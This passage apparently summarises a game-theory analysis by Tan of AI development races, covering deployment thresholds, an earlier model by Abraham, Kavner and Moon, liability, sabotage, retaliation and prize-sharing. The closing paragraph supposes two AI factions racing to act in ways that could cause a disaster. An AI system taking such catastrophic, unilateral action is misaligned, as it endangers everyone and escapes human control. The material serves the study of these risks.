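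Tan's result depends on the rival deploying if the player waits. If waiting created an even chance that the rival would stop too, the expected damage would no longer cancel out, and the threshold would rise to 25 points when *D* is 100 and 137.5 when it is 1,000. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can agree to hold back if the danger is large enough compared with the advantage of winning. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

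The first mover would also hesitate if he faced a penalty that fell only on him. In the example, an expected private loss of 40 points would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment, but courts could not collect damages if the disaster killed everyone. Sabotage under MAIM might impose a private loss earlier, and nuclear retaliation might too if the loser's weapons survived. Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the second player were guaranteed 40 per cent of it and *D* were 100, neither player would deploy until the prize was large enough to justify the risk.

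Two AI factions that both valued all human lives could end up in the same kind of race. If either could cause a disaster alone and each expected the other to go ahead, valuing people more would not make either of them wait.
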